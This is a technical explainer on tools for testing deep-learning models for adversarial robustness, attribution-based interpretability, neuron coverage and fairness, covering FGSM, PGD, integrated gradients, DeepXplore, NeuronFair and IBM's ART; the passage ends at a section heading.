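# Testing Adversarial Robustness and Interpretability Together: Why the Tools Are Separate and What Unified Tools Have Achieved

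## What robustness tests and interpretability tests measure

A deep-learning model is a computer program that uses a very large set of numbers, called weights, to turn an input, such as a photograph, into an output, such as the label "cat". A training procedure adjusts the weights until the outputs fit a large collection of examples. Adversarial robustness is the degree to which a model keeps giving correct outputs when someone alters its inputs to mislead it. Interpretability is the degree to which people can work out why the model gives the outputs it does.

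Developers, auditors and researchers test models for robustness and interpretability, mostly with separate software. Much of that software also works with only one framework, the software used to build and run models, such as PyTorch, TensorFlow, Keras or JAX. A few groups have built unified tools, which test at least robustness and interpretability on the same model. What the two kinds of test compute determines whether a tester can learn anything from a unified tool that two separate tools would not reveal. The tests share more computation than you would expect from the separate software.

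### Adversarial examples

An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly to make a model get it wrong. Usually the input is an image, the change is too small for a person to notice, and the model assigns the wrong label.

Training makes a useful comparison. Write $f_\theta$ for a model with weights $\theta$, $x$ for an input, $y$ for its correct label, and $L$ for the loss, a number that grows as the output gets further from $y$. Training searches for weights that keep the average loss low over the data $D$:

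$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\,[L(f_\theta(x),y)]$$

An attacker leaves the weights alone and searches over the input:

$$\max_{\delta\in\Delta}\; L(f_\theta(x+\delta),y)$$

Here $\delta$ is the perturbation that the attacker adds to the input, and $\Delta$ is the set of perturbations that the tester allows. Soklaski, Goodwin and colleagues (2022), in *Tools and Practices for Responsible AI Engineering*, put the two problems side by side in this way to explain why ordinary training software is poorly suited to attacks. Without the constraint $\Delta$, replacing a photograph of a cat with one of a dog would count as a successful attack. A common choice allows any perturbation that changes no pixel by more than a small amount $\varepsilon$ (the "max norm" or $\ell_\infty$ limit).

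*AI-Compass* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2024) uses a second form of the same idea for its testing tool, which is to find the altered input $x'$ closest to $x$ that changes the model's output. The first form suits tests with a fixed budget, where the tester picks $\varepsilon$, attacks every image in a test set and reports the attack success rate, the share of attacked inputs on which the model errs. The second form gives the distance from $x$ to $x'$ for each input.

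The oldest attack still in wide use takes a single step. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, called it the fast gradient sign method, or FGSM:

$$x_{\text{adv}} = x + \varepsilon\,\operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(f_\theta(x),y)\big)$$

The gradient $\nabla_x L$ gives, for each pixel, the rate at which the loss would rise if that pixel's value increased slightly. The sign function keeps only the sign of each rate, $+1$ or $-1$. Multiplying by $\varepsilon$ then changes every pixel by the full permitted amount in the direction that raises the loss.

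Such a crude step works because many small changes add up. Suppose the model's score were a weighted sum of $n$ pixel values, with weights of average size $m$. Shifting every pixel by $\varepsilon$ in the direction of its weight's sign changes the score by $\varepsilon m n$, which grows with the number of pixels even though each pixel moves by only $\varepsilon$. The effects of random noise of the same size cancel out on average, so a test with random noise is a poor substitute for an attack. On MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, Goodfellow and colleagues set $\varepsilon$ to 0.25 on a pixel scale from 0 to 1. One of their networks misclassified 89.4% of the resulting images, with an average confidence of 97.6%.

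Projected gradient descent, or PGD, repeats the step many times:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+\Delta}\Big(x^{t} + \alpha\,\operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(f_\theta(x^{t}),y)\big)\Big)$$

Here $t$ is the step number and $\alpha$ is the step size. After each step, the projection $\Pi_{x+\Delta}$ moves any pixel that differs from its original value by more than $\varepsilon$ back to the edge of the permitted range. Because PGD recomputes the gradient at every step, it can follow a curved path that FGSM would miss.

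Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made PGD the standard attack. They start from the maximisation above. If the loss stays small for every perturbation in $\Delta$, no permitted attack can succeed. Nobody can compute that maximum exactly for a large network, so they checked how well PGD approximates it. For a handful of images, they started the attack from 100,000 random points each and found that the final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers. They conjectured that no other attack using only gradients would do much better. This is good evidence but, as they acknowledge, not proof, since an isolated worse input could still exist. A successful attack proves that the network is vulnerable on that input, but a failed one shows only that a strong search found no adversarial example.

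### Attribution

An attribution assigns each input feature a score for how much it contributed to a prediction. For an image, the scores form a heat map over the pixels. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) defines attribution relative to a baseline $x'$, an input that represents the absence of signal, such as an all-black image. For a model output $F(x)$ between 0 and 1, the attribution is a list $(a_1,\dots,a_n)$, where $a_i$ is the contribution of feature $x_i$.

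Using the gradient of the output with respect to $x_i$ as $a_i$ can assign zero to a feature that changed the output. Suppose a function of one variable rises steadily from 0 at $x=0$ to 1 at $x=1$ and stays at 1 for all larger $x$. At $x=2$ the gradient is zero, so the only feature gets a score of zero, although it alone moved the output from 0 to 1.

Sundararajan and colleagues repair this by collecting gradients along the whole straight line from the baseline to the input. They call the method integrated gradients:

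$$IG_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_{0}^{1}\frac{\partial F\big(x'+\alpha(x-x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

The variable $\alpha$ (unrelated to the PGD step size) goes from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the input. The integral is the average gradient along this line, and the factor in front is the change in feature $i$ from baseline to input. In the small example, the gradient is 1 over the first half of the line and 0 over the second, so the average is one half. The feature changes by 2, so its attribution is 1, which equals the change in the output. Integrated gradients always add up to the change in the output, $F(x)-F(x')$, a property called completeness. In practice, a program replaces the integral with a sum over 20 to 300 points, which is usually accurate to within 5%. The tester can check the result by adding up the attributions and comparing the total with $F(x)-F(x')$.

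FGSM, PGD and integrated gradients all differentiate with respect to the input. FGSM and PGD are attacks that use the gradient of the loss to change the input, while integrated gradients adds up gradients of the output to score the input's features. All three call the framework's gradient routine, which is one reason so many robustness and interpretability tools depend on a particular framework.

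Some attribution methods don't use gradients. *RISE* (Petsiuk, Das and Saenko, 2018) covers an image with thousands of random masks, one at a time, and runs the model on each masked copy. It then averages the masks, weighting each by the probability the model gave to the class in question, so pixels that were visible when the probability was high get high scores. This takes a lot of computation, with 4,000 masks per image for one network and 8,000 for another.

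### Scoring an explanation: insertion and deletion

A heat map always looks like something, so testers want to know whether it reflects what the model actually computes. The usual word for this is faithfulness. Petsiuk and colleagues proposed two scores for it that later tools, AI-Compass among them, adopted. The deletion score works as follows:

1. Run the model on the full image and record the probability of the predicted class.
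2. Rank the pixels by attribution, highest first.
3. Replace the next batch of pixels in the ranking with a constant value such as black, run the model again and record the new probability.
4. Repeat until none of the original image is left.
5. Plot the probability against the fraction of pixels removed, and take the area under the curve.

A low area is good because it means the prediction depended on the pixels marked as important. In a made-up example, the probability goes 0.9, 0.4, 0.1, 0, 0 as the tester removes a quarter of the image at a time, which gives a deletion score of about 0.24. A worse ranking of the same pixels might give 0.9, 0.85, 0.8, 0.5, 0, and a score of 0.65.

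For the insertion score, the tester starts from a blurred copy, restores the original pixels in order of attribution and again measures the area. This time a high value is good. Both scores lie between 0 and 1 (*Explanation-based Training with Differentiable Insertion/Deletion Metric-aware Regularizers*, 2023).

The filling affects the result. If the tester restores an oval patch onto a plain grey canvas, its sharp edges may lead the classifier to report a balloon. Petsiuk and colleagues therefore start insertion from a blurred image. For deletion they keep the constant colour, because a good classifier can often fill in a small blurred patch from its surroundings. With these settings, on a network called ResNet50, RISE scored 0.108 for deletion and 0.727 for insertion. Grad-CAM, a method that reads values from inside the network, scored 0.123 and 0.677. RISE did better on both tests, but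 the scores don't show whether 0.727 is good enough for any purpose. They also depend on the model's initial confidence, which complicates comparisons between models.

A good score is also not evidence that the model is good. If a classifier recognises cows by the grass they stand on, a faithful heat map will highlight the grass and get an excellent deletion score.

### Four levels of access

The tests that can be run on a model depend on how much access its owner gives the tester. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes black-box access (queries and outputs), white-box access (everything inside the model) and grey-box levels in between. It treats information about the model's development as a separate category. For the tests in this field, four levels of access are more convenient.

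| What the tester has | Robustness tests | Interpretability tests |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs only | Attacks by repeated queries; transfer attacks | RISE; insertion and deletion scores |
| Input gradients | FGSM; PGD | Integrated gradients |
| Layer activations and weights | Attacks on the model's internal representations | Grad-CAM; study of individual neurons and circuits |
| Training data | Search for data that someone has poisoned | Tracing an output back to training examples |

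The tests in the top row don't all need the same output from the model. Some robustness tests work when the model returns only the final label, because an attacker can still count errors. RISE needs the probability of a class, and so do the insertion and deletion scores, the standard measure of faithfulness. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) counts log-probabilities as grey-box access.

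Transfer attacks are another odd case, because they use gradients from a source model but need only outputs from the target. The attacker computes an adversarial example on the source model and then tries it on the target. These attacks are usually weaker than direct ones. Mądry and colleagues trained a network to resist attack on CIFAR10, a set of small colour photographs. It labelled about 64% of images correctly under transfer attacks and 46% under the strongest attack that used its own gradients, so a tester with access only to its outputs would have rated it 18 percentage points higher.

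Neuron coverage, which is not in the table, also needs the third level. It is the share of a network's neurons that a set of test inputs activates above a threshold, so the tester must see the neurons' activations to measure it.

Training data has its own row because access to the model does not usually include it. An auditor with white-box access typically sees the weights, the training procedure and the source code but not the data, according to *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024). Someone who has the data and the training recipe can rerun training and use every internal signal. With query access alone, a tester gets one response at a time, and *Exploring Training Data Attribution under Limited Access Constraints* (2025) treats this as a separate scenario for tracing outputs to their origins. Most attacks and attributions need only test inputs. In AI-Compass, only the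 part that removes neurons to see which ones matter also needs training data.

### Why the two kinds of test grew apart

The division was already visible in the literature by 2018, when the subtitle of *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* listed adversarial attack and interpretability as separate items.

The tools are separate partly because the tests measure different things. A robustness tester searches a whole neighbourhood of inputs for the worst one and has little interest in why the model fails there. Someone who computes an attribution holds one input fixed and tries to explain the model's output, which may be correct. Casper and colleagues add that queries can show that a failure exists, but no finite number of them can show that none does. Understanding the computation inside a model could in principle provide evidence that no failure exists, though they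 concede that nobody yet knows how to do this thoroughly for large models.

The deeper reason is probably that testers can check whether a label is wrong. The test set includes the correct answers, and the perturbation is small enough that the answer should not change, so an attack either succeeds or fails. Testers still have to choose $\varepsilon$ and decide which changes count as small, but once they agree on those, they can agree on which attacks succeed.

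Explanations have no such set of correct answers to be checked against. Sundararajan and colleagues reported in 2017 that they could not find an empirical test that distinguished a bad attribution method from a badly behaved model or from artefacts of perturbing the image. Human judgement cannot supply the correct answers either. If people drew a box around the car in an image and the test required the heat map to fall inside it, an accurate explanation would fail whenever the model had actually used the road.

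In *Unifying VXAI*, Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues (2025) reviewed automatic metrics for evaluating explanations and found more than 400, including variants, in 362 publications. Many differ only in a setting or a dataset, so a fairer count is the 41 groups into which the reviewers sorted them. Of these groups, 18 directly target faithfulness, which the reviewers call "fidelity". Few metrics of any kind come with a threshold for what counts as a good explanation.

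Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, prove that some common faithfulness metrics can rank the same two explanations in opposite order. Two of the criteria they examine, sufficiency and comprehensiveness, are closely related to insertion and deletion. Sufficiency measures how well the prediction holds up when only the highlighted features remain, and comprehensiveness measures how far it falls when those features are removed.

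Sufficiency and comprehensiveness can favour different explanations of the same prediction. For example, a film-review classifier might add 0.6 to its "positive" score if the text contains "superb" or "excellent", and 0.3 if it contains "funny". A review containing all three words scores 0.9. One explanation highlights "superb" and another highlights "funny". Sufficiency measures how much of the score remains when only the highlighted word is kept. It favours the first explanation, because "superb" alone scores 0.6 and "funny" alone scores 0.3. Comprehensiveness measures how much the score falls when the highlighted word is deleted. It favours the second, because deleting "funny" lowers the score by 0.3, while deleting "superb" changes nothing since "excellent" is still there.

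Neither metric is wrong. Shanklin and colleagues argue that an explanation does not by itself specify what it claims. Here, "superb" is enough for a high score but not necessary for one, so the verdict depends on which claim is tested. They reconstruct eight criteria, including insertion, that differ in what the explanation is taken to assert, which altered inputs are compared, and how the results are combined. They argue that a tester can reach a definite verdict after settling these choices. The choices should depend on what the explanation is for, so a general-purpose tool has no obvious default.

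The conflict occurs in practice as well as in constructed cases. *When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?* (2026) applies two pass-or-fail faithfulness metrics to explanations that language models wrote for their answers. On one question-answering dataset, the two metrics gave opposite results on an average of 48% of samples across four models, close to the 50% expected from two coin tosses.

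Differences in model access also separated robustness tests from interpretability tests, to a limited extent. People who attack deployed systems often see only outputs, so attack software added query methods and transfer attacks. Many interpretability researchers studied activations and weights instead. But PGD, an attack, and integrated gradients, an interpretability method, both need input gradients, so access alone would not have prevented anyone from putting them in one tool.

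Robustness and interpretability also tend to serve different users. Mądry and colleagues motivate their work on robustness with driverless cars, face recognition and malware detection, where somebody may have an interest in making the model fail. Explanations often go to people with no technical role. In the United States, a creditor who refuses a loan must tell the applicant the principal reasons, which must accurately reflect the factors its model scored. Shanklin and colleagues analyse a method for producing these notices that researchers at the bank Wells Fargo proposed. The method compares the applicant with an approved reference profile, divides the difference in score among factors such as credit history, and names those that contribute most.

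Security engineers use attack success rates and applicants use refusal notices, and neither group would learn much from the other's information. But a refusal notice is also meant to help the applicant do better next time, and for that it would help to know the smallest change to the application that would have led to approval. The formula for that change is the minimum-distance definition of an adversarial example.

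## DeepXplore and NeuronFair, tools built for one kind of test

Many early tools for testing neural networks came from software engineers, who carried over code coverage from ordinary program testing. Code coverage is the share of a program's lines that run at least once during the tests. Low coverage is a warning because a bug on a line that never ran will go unnoticed. The measure is useless for neural networks as it stands, because a network's code does much the same arithmetic for every input, and counting executed lines doesn't measure what the network has learned, which is in its weights. *DeepXplore* (Pei, Cao and colleagues, 2017) ran ten randomly chosen inputs through each of fifteen networks and reached 100% code coverage every time.

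Pei and colleagues built a tool, also called DeepXplore, around a replacement measure, neuron coverage. Most of the researchers who followed also picked one question, defined a measure for it and published software to compute it.

### Finding errors without labels

A person normally has to supply the right answers for new test inputs. DeepXplore avoids this with differential testing, which software engineers had already used on compilers and PDF viewers. The tester gives the same input to several programs that should do the same job and looks for disagreement. If two driving networks steer left and a third steers right, the tester knows at least one is wrong without anyone labeling the input.

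DeepXplore starts from a seed image $x$ that all the networks assign to the same class $c$. It picks one network $F_j$ at random and changes the image to increase

$$\sum_{k\neq j} F_k(x)[c]\;-\;\lambda_1 F_j(x)[c]\;+\;\lambda_2 f_n(x)$$

Here $F_k(x)[c]$ is the probability that network $k$ gives to class $c$. The first two terms reward images that the other networks still assign to $c$ while $F_j$ moves away from it. In the last term, $f_n(x)$ is the output of a neuron $n$ that no test input has activated so far. The weights $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ set the balance. The search then runs as follows:

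1. Compute the gradient of the objective with respect to the input.
2. Alter the gradient so that the resulting change is realistic.
3. Move the input a small step along it.
4. If the networks now disagree, save the input and record which neurons it activated. Otherwise return to step 1.

DeepXplore uses gradient ascent on the input, as PGD does, but limits the kind of change rather than its size. For photographs, Pei and colleagues let it brighten or darken the whole image, cover one rectangle, or scatter small black patches that imitate dirt on a lens. For Android apps, it could add entries to the file that declares an app's permissions but could not remove any, so that the app would still work.

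They tested three networks on each of five tasks, with 2,000 seeds per run.

| Task | Disagreements found, for each of the three networks |
|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 1,073; 1,968; 827 |
| Photographs from ImageNet, a large labelled collection | 1,969; 1,976; 1,996 |
| Steering from road images | 1,720; 1,866; 1,930 |
| Malicious PDF files | 1,103; 789; 1,253 |
| Malicious Android apps | 2,000; 2,000; 2,000 |

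In one case, a steering network correctly turned left on the original image but turned right into the guardrail when DeepXplore darkened the image slightly. On average, DeepXplore found an error in less than a second on a laptop.

These numbers are good evidence that the networks were fragile, although a disagreement alone doesn't show which network is wrong. Pei and colleagues treated the majority's answer as the correct label. When they retrained three digit-recognition networks with 100 of the new inputs labeled this way, accuracy rose by 1–3% more than with the same number of random or adversarial inputs.

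The method finds nothing when all the networks make the same mistake. Pei and colleagues think this is rare because developers mostly build their networks independently. Transfer attacks give some reason to doubt this, since they work only because an input that fools one network often fools another. The method can also fail when the networks are nearly identical. When the training sets of two digit-recognition networks differed by one image out of 60,000, it found no disagreement within 1,000 steps.

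DeepXplore is a white-box tool that runs on TensorFlow and Keras. It uses TensorFlow to treat any neuron inside a network as an output and differentiate it with respect to the input, so moving DeepXplore to another framework would mean rewriting its core.

### Neuron coverage on a toy network

A neuron counts as covered if at least one test input pushes its output above the threshold. Suppose a network has five neurons and the test set has two photographs.

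| | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photograph 1 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0 |
| Photograph 2 | 0.8 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.1 |

With a threshold of 0.5, the first photograph covers A and D and the second covers A and C. Together they cover three of the five neurons, or 60%. DeepXplore would next try to activate B or E. With a threshold of 0, the same photographs cover 80% of the neurons, and with 0.75 they cover 20%. A coverage figure therefore means very little unless the threshold is reported with it.

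To support the measure, Pei and colleagues showed that different kinds of input activate different neurons. In a digit network with 268 neurons, each image activated about 84. Two images of the same digit shared 74 active neurons on average, and two images of different digits shared 46. A varied test set should therefore cover more neurons than a repetitive one, but this result doesn't show that covering more neurons exposes more errors.

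They also ran DeepXplore on digits with and without the coverage term, three times each, and the results are weaker than their summary suggests. With the term, coverage rose by only 1.1 to 1.3 percentage points, and the tool found 10–14% fewer disagreements. What they call the diversity of the inputs rose by 7–30%, but they measured it as the average pixel change from the seed, not as how much the images differ from one another.

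Two follow-up tools kept the basic idea. One of them, DeepGauge, made the count finer. In its k-multisection coverage, as *TensorFuzz* (2018) summarises it, the tester records each neuron's range of outputs during training, divides the range into $k$ sections and counts the sections that the tests reach. If neuron A ranged from 0 to 1 in training and $k$ is 4, its outputs for both photographs fall in the top quarter, so the tests cover one of A's four sections. Other DeepGauge criteria count outputs beyond the training range or record which neurons are the most active in each layer.

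DeepTest also uses neuron coverage, but it generates its inputs differently from DeepXplore. According to *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks*, it applies image transformations to road scenes in a greedy search for higher coverage. It also replaces DeepXplore's extra networks with a metamorphic relation, a rule about how the outputs for two related inputs should compare. For instance, darkening a road image should hardly change the steering angle.

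*An Overview of Structural Coverage Metrics for Testing Neural Networks* (Usman, Sun and colleagues, 2022) presents DNNCov, a dedicated coverage tool that reports six coverage measures for a network.

### The evidence against coverage

By then several groups had tested whether coverage is worth measuring. In *There is Limited Correlation between Coverage and Robustness for Deep Neural Networks*, Dong, Liu and colleagues (2019) trained 25 networks on MNIST and CIFAR10. They attacked each network in three ways and retrained it separately on the results of each attack, which gave 100 networks in all. For each one they computed eight coverage measures and two estimates of robustness, the CLEVER score and the Lipschitz constant. The CLEVER score approximates the size of the smallest perturbation that can change the label, and the Lipschitz constant limits how fast the output can change as the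 input changes. The work took more than 6,100 GPU hours.

Neuron coverage did not indicate robustness. It had a weak negative correlation (−0.16 to −0.29) with CLEVER scores, which are higher for more robust networks, and no significant correlation with the Lipschitz constant. Only one coverage measure, from DeepGauge, had a positive correlation with robustness, a weak one on CIFAR10.

This part of the study is weaker evidence against coverage than it looks. Dong and colleagues ran all the networks for a dataset on the same test images, so the differences in coverage came from the networks. Coverage is meant for comparing sets of tests on one network. Their retraining result is more relevant, because developers collect high-coverage tests partly to retrain on them. Larger gains in coverage did not go with larger gains in robustness for any measure, and for one measure the relation was negative.

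In *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?*, Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues (2020) checked whether test sets with higher neuron coverage also had higher attack success rates. They generated the tests with PGD and the Carlini–Wagner attack, which searches for a small change that alters the label, and added a term to both attacks that spreads activity over more neurons. By varying the term's strength and other settings, they made 2,095 test sets of 100 images each for eight networks.

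The correlation was strong and positive in 2 of 64 combinations of network, attack and threshold, and negative in 33. As the weight of the new term rose from zero to its maximum, the average attack success rate fell from 65% to 35%. Higher coverage also tended to make the images look less natural.

Harel-Canada and colleagues call a correlation strong only if it is at least 0.7, but the average correlations lie between −0.38 and 0.10, so coverage would also fail a lower threshold. Any search does worse at its first goal when it is given a second, and DeepXplore's own experiment had the same trade-off. A tester with limited time should still care about that trade-off. Harel-Canada and colleagues warn against making coverage the objective when generating tests, but they don't call it useless.

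*Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading* (2019) offers an explanation for why the coverage-guided tools found so many errors. Adversarial examples lie almost everywhere in the space that the criteria divide up, so a search for errors will find them whether or not it is also guided by coverage. Yan, Tao and colleagues (2020) compared coverage-guided generation directly with gradient-based attacks in *Correlations between Deep Neural Network Model Coverage Criteria and Model Quality*. The coverage-guided method was less effective, according to the summary by Yang, Shi and colleagues (2022) in *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks*.

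Some researchers responded with better measures. In *Importance-Driven Deep Learning System Testing* (2020), Gerasimou, Eniser and colleagues account for each neuron's importance to the network's behaviour, and report that this helps to judge how varied a test set is. In 2023, Yuan and colleagues proposed Neural Coverage (NLC), which drops the threshold and measures how widely the outputs of a layer's neurons vary, individually and together.

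Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting “Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing”*, found a basic flaw in NLC: adding tests can lower the score. If two tests give a neuron outputs of 10 and −10, the variance is 100. Adding two tests with outputs of 5 and −5 lowers it to 62.5. Yuan and colleagues avoid this by ignoring any test that lowers the score, but the score then depends on the order of the tests. When Kim and colleagues shuffled the same ImageNet images, the score varied by up to 10.4%.

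The same critics, Kim and colleagues, also make the best case for coverage in general. They argue that coverage and the ability to reveal faults are separate qualities. A test set of only adversarial examples may expose many errors but leave most ordinary cases untested. They add that coverage studies have mostly counted only adversarial examples as faults, although developers also worry about coding mistakes and badly chosen training settings. They would rather judge coverage by planting such faults in copies of a network and counting how many the tests detect.

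That would be a fairer trial of neuron coverage than the ones it failed. However, Kim and colleagues also say there is no comprehensive benchmark of real faults yet. Until somebody runs such a trial, testers may be able to use low coverage to find gaps in their tests, but they can learn almost nothing from high coverage about whether the network is safe to use.

### NeuronFair and the search for unequal pairs

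*NeuronFair* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) introduced a tool for fairness testing, which already had its own tools by then. NeuronFair first finds the neurons that react to one fact about a person, such as gender, and aims its tests at those, whereas neuron coverage treats all neurons alike.

These tools look for individual discrimination, meaning pairs of inputs that differ only in a protected attribute, such as gender, race or age, but get different predictions. As with DeepXplore, the tester doesn't need to know the correct prediction, because the difference is itself the fault. Themis counts how often such pairs occur, and Aequitas looks for more pairs near those it has already found. SymbGen fits a simpler model around an input and searches along that model's decision boundary. ADF and EIDIG, both made for deep networks, follow gradients of the network's output.

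NeuronFair works from inside the network. For each real record $x_i$ it makes a twin $x'_i$ that differs only in the protected attribute, and gives neuron $k$ the score

$$z^k = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big|f^k(x_i)-f^k(x'_i)\big|$$

where $f^k$ is the neuron's output and $N$ is the number of pairs. If a neuron outputs 0.9 for a man's record and 0.2 for the same record marked female, the pair contributes 0.7. A neuron that ignores gender scores zero.

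The tool rescales the scores to lie between 0 and 1. For each layer, it plots the share of neurons that score above a threshold as the threshold rises, and takes the area under the curve. This area equals the layer's average score, though Zheng and colleagues present it as a new measure of discrimination. The tool selects the layer with the largest area as the "most biased" and searches it for biased neurons. These are the neurons that score above a cut-off, which is set so that the share of neurons above it equals the cut-off itself. A cut-off of 0.33 therefore selects about a third of the layer.

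The search for new pairs has two phases. In the first, NeuronFair does the following:

1. Take a record and create its twin.
2. If the network treats the two differently, save the pair.
3. Otherwise, compute the gradient of an objective that pushes the twins' activity apart on the biased neurons.
4. Change every attribute except the protected one by a fixed step in the direction of the gradient's sign, and return to step 1 with the changed record.

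Step 4 is close to FGSM but adds momentum, which carries over part of the previous step's direction. The tool also adds a few randomly chosen neurons to the objective so that the results vary more. The second phase starts from the saved pairs and makes smaller changes to find more pairs nearby.

Zheng and colleagues tested NeuronFair on five sets of records and two sets of face images. For gender in census data, it found 122,370 unequal pairs, while EIDIG, its closest rival, found 57,386. For gender in German credit data, it found only 6% more than EIDIG, and for race in COMPAS, a set of criminal-justice records, it found 16% fewer. The advertised average speed-up of 535% depends heavily on the comparison with SymbGen, which is very slow. NeuronFair took 79% as long as EIDIG.

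Retraining on pairs from either NeuronFair or EIDIG makes a model's predictions depend on gender much less often, and having twice as many pairs makes little difference. Before retraining, the prediction changed for 2.88% of randomly sampled census inputs when gender changed. Retraining on a tenth of NeuronFair's pairs cut this to 0.19%, and retraining on a tenth of EIDIG's cut it to 0.21%.

The evidence that the biased neurons matter is mixed. In the census network, the tool marked 24 of the 32 neurons in one layer, so the label is not very selective. NeuronFair's unequal pairs activated all 24, as expected, because the tool is designed to activate them. Stronger evidence is that unequal pairs from ADF and EIDIG, which are not designed to target such neurons, activated 15 and 18 of them, and that failed attempts from all three tools activated none. Zheng and colleagues also observed less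 discrimination when they set such neurons to zero, which is more direct evidence of a causal role.

Face images have no gender field to edit, so NeuronFair trains a second classifier to recognise gender and uses FGSM to alter the image until that classifier's prediction changes. It then treats the altered image as the same face with a different gender. This is the weakest part of the work, because the person in the picture may look exactly as before after such a small change. If the face detector treats the two images differently, it may be vulnerable to adversarial examples, and the test can't distinguish that from discrimination.

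### Why NeuronFair is hard to classify

Zheng and colleagues call NeuronFair an interpretable white-box fairness test. "White-box" refers to the access it needs, "fairness" to the fault it looks for, and "interpretable" to how it guides the search. A survey that sorts tools into families has to choose one of these labels, and Zhu and colleagues put NeuronFair under interpretability in theirs. They also object that it relies on a specific framework. The image experiments do use pretrained networks from Keras, while the tabular data came through AI Fairness 360, IBM's fairness toolkit. On face images, NeuronFair also runs an adversarial attack, but its published results include no attack success rate.

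NeuronFair's interpretability is also narrow. It identifies neurons that react to a protected attribute across many records, but it doesn't compute attributions for a single decision, so a refused loan applicant couldn't use it to find out why they were refused.

Still, NeuronFair uses an interpretation of the network to decide where to look for failures, which two separate tools would not do unless someone connected them. It is unclear whether this explains its lead over EIDIG, because Zheng and colleagues also credit momentum and the random neurons, and they compare NeuronFair only with other tools. Running the same search with randomly chosen neurons in place of the biased ones would show how much the interpretation contributes.

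## IBM's toolkits and SecML, divided by property and by framework

IBM released three open-source toolkits, each for a different property of a model. AI Fairness 360 measures unequal treatment and tries to reduce it. Zheng and colleagues obtained the census and credit records they used for NeuronFair through this toolkit. The Adversarial Robustness Toolbox (ART) contains attacks and defences. AI Explainability 360 contains explanation methods, and it had eight in 2019, according to *A Comprehensive Taxonomy for Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2021).

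Unlike DeepXplore or NeuronFair, each toolkit offers many methods through one interface. ART also overcame the early tools' restriction to a single framework, because its attacks run on models from several. A tester who also wants explanations still has to connect the model to a second package, although ART's way of handling different frameworks would work for some explanation methods too.

### How ART attacks a model from any framework

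ART's attacks call a wrapper, never PyTorch or TensorFlow directly. The wrapper gives every model the same few functions, whatever its framework. *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox v1.0.0* (Nicolae, Sinn and colleagues, 2018) describes these functions in detail, and four of them matter here.

| Function | What it returns | Example of use |
|---|---|---|
| `predict` | Class probabilities or raw scores | Checking whether an attack has worked |
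| `loss_gradient` | Gradient of the loss with respect to the input | FGSM and PGD |
| `class_gradient` | Gradient of each class's score with respect to the input | Attacks that look for the pixels that most favour a chosen class |
| `get_activations` | Outputs of one hidden layer | Detecting attacked inputs or poisoned training data |

An FGSM attack on a PyTorch model then goes like this:

1. The tester puts the model in ART's PyTorch wrapper and states the range of valid pixel values.
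2. The attack calls `predict` to get the model's current label for each image.
3. It calls `loss_gradient`. The wrapper runs the model in PyTorch, uses PyTorch's gradient routine and returns the result as an ordinary array of numbers.
4. The attack applies the FGSM formula to that array to get the altered image.
5. It moves any pixel that has left the valid range back to the edge of that range.

Only the wrapper's code depends on PyTorch. For a TensorFlow model, the tester swaps the wrapper and the attack stays the same.

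This works for most attacks because an attack is a search over inputs. The search uses predictions to measure how the model responds to an input and, ideally, input gradients to find which small change would make the response worse. The formulas for FGSM and PGD don't refer to layers, so both attacks work without information about how many layers the model has or what they do.

Some attacks don't need gradients either. ART can wrap any Python function that returns predictions, which is enough for attacks that work by repeated queries. Another wrapper estimates the gradient from many predictions, so a tester can run a gradient attack on a model that returns only outputs. The US defence department later built a testing package, HEART, on top of ART.

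The same functions would support several explanation methods. RISE needs only `predict`. Integrated gradients needs `class_gradient` at a few dozen points between the baseline and the input, so a tester could write it as a short loop around ART's wrapper and run it on every neural-network framework ART supports. For these methods, differences between frameworks can't explain why IBM kept robustness and explanation in separate packages.

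Grad-CAM, by contrast, needs a layer's activations and the gradient of the class score with respect to them. `get_activations` returns the activations, but none of the functions returns that gradient, because both gradient functions differentiate with respect to the input. Finding the right layer can also be hard. Nicolae and colleagues warn that the wrapper's list of layer names may be wrong, since it depends on what ART can extract from the underlying model.

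### Foolbox and EvalDNN

Foolbox had much the same design a year earlier. Rauber, Brendel and Bethge (2017) complained that the code for most attacks was either unavailable or tied to a single framework. Their interface gets predictions and gradients from each framework. It initially supported TensorFlow, PyTorch, Theano, Lasagne, Keras and MXNet, and they considered it easy to add more.

Foolbox uses the minimum-distance definition of an adversarial example and averages the distances over the inputs to score the model's robustness:

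$$R = \Big\langle \min_{\delta}\, d(x, x+\delta) \Big\rangle_x \quad \text{such that } x+\delta \text{ is adversarial}$$

Here $d$ is a distance measure and the angle brackets denote an average over inputs. Finding the true minimum is close to impossible, so Rauber and colleagues recommend running as many attacks as possible and keeping the smallest successful perturbation for each input. A library with many attacks makes this much easier.

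Foolbox can also combine the predictions of one model with the gradients of another. This lets a tester run a transfer attack on a model that has no usable gradients, using gradients from a similar model and checking progress against the target's predictions.

EvalDNN, presented at the software engineering conference ICSE in 2020, measures accuracy, neuron coverage and robustness on models from four frameworks. It needs more access to a model than Foolbox does, because measuring neuron coverage requires reading values in the hidden layers, though not changing them. EvalDNN doesn't compute attributions, and the evidence against neuron coverage makes its coverage scores hard to use. It does show that a common wrapper can reach hidden layers in all four frameworks if someone writes the code for each.

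### Why explanation methods are harder to move

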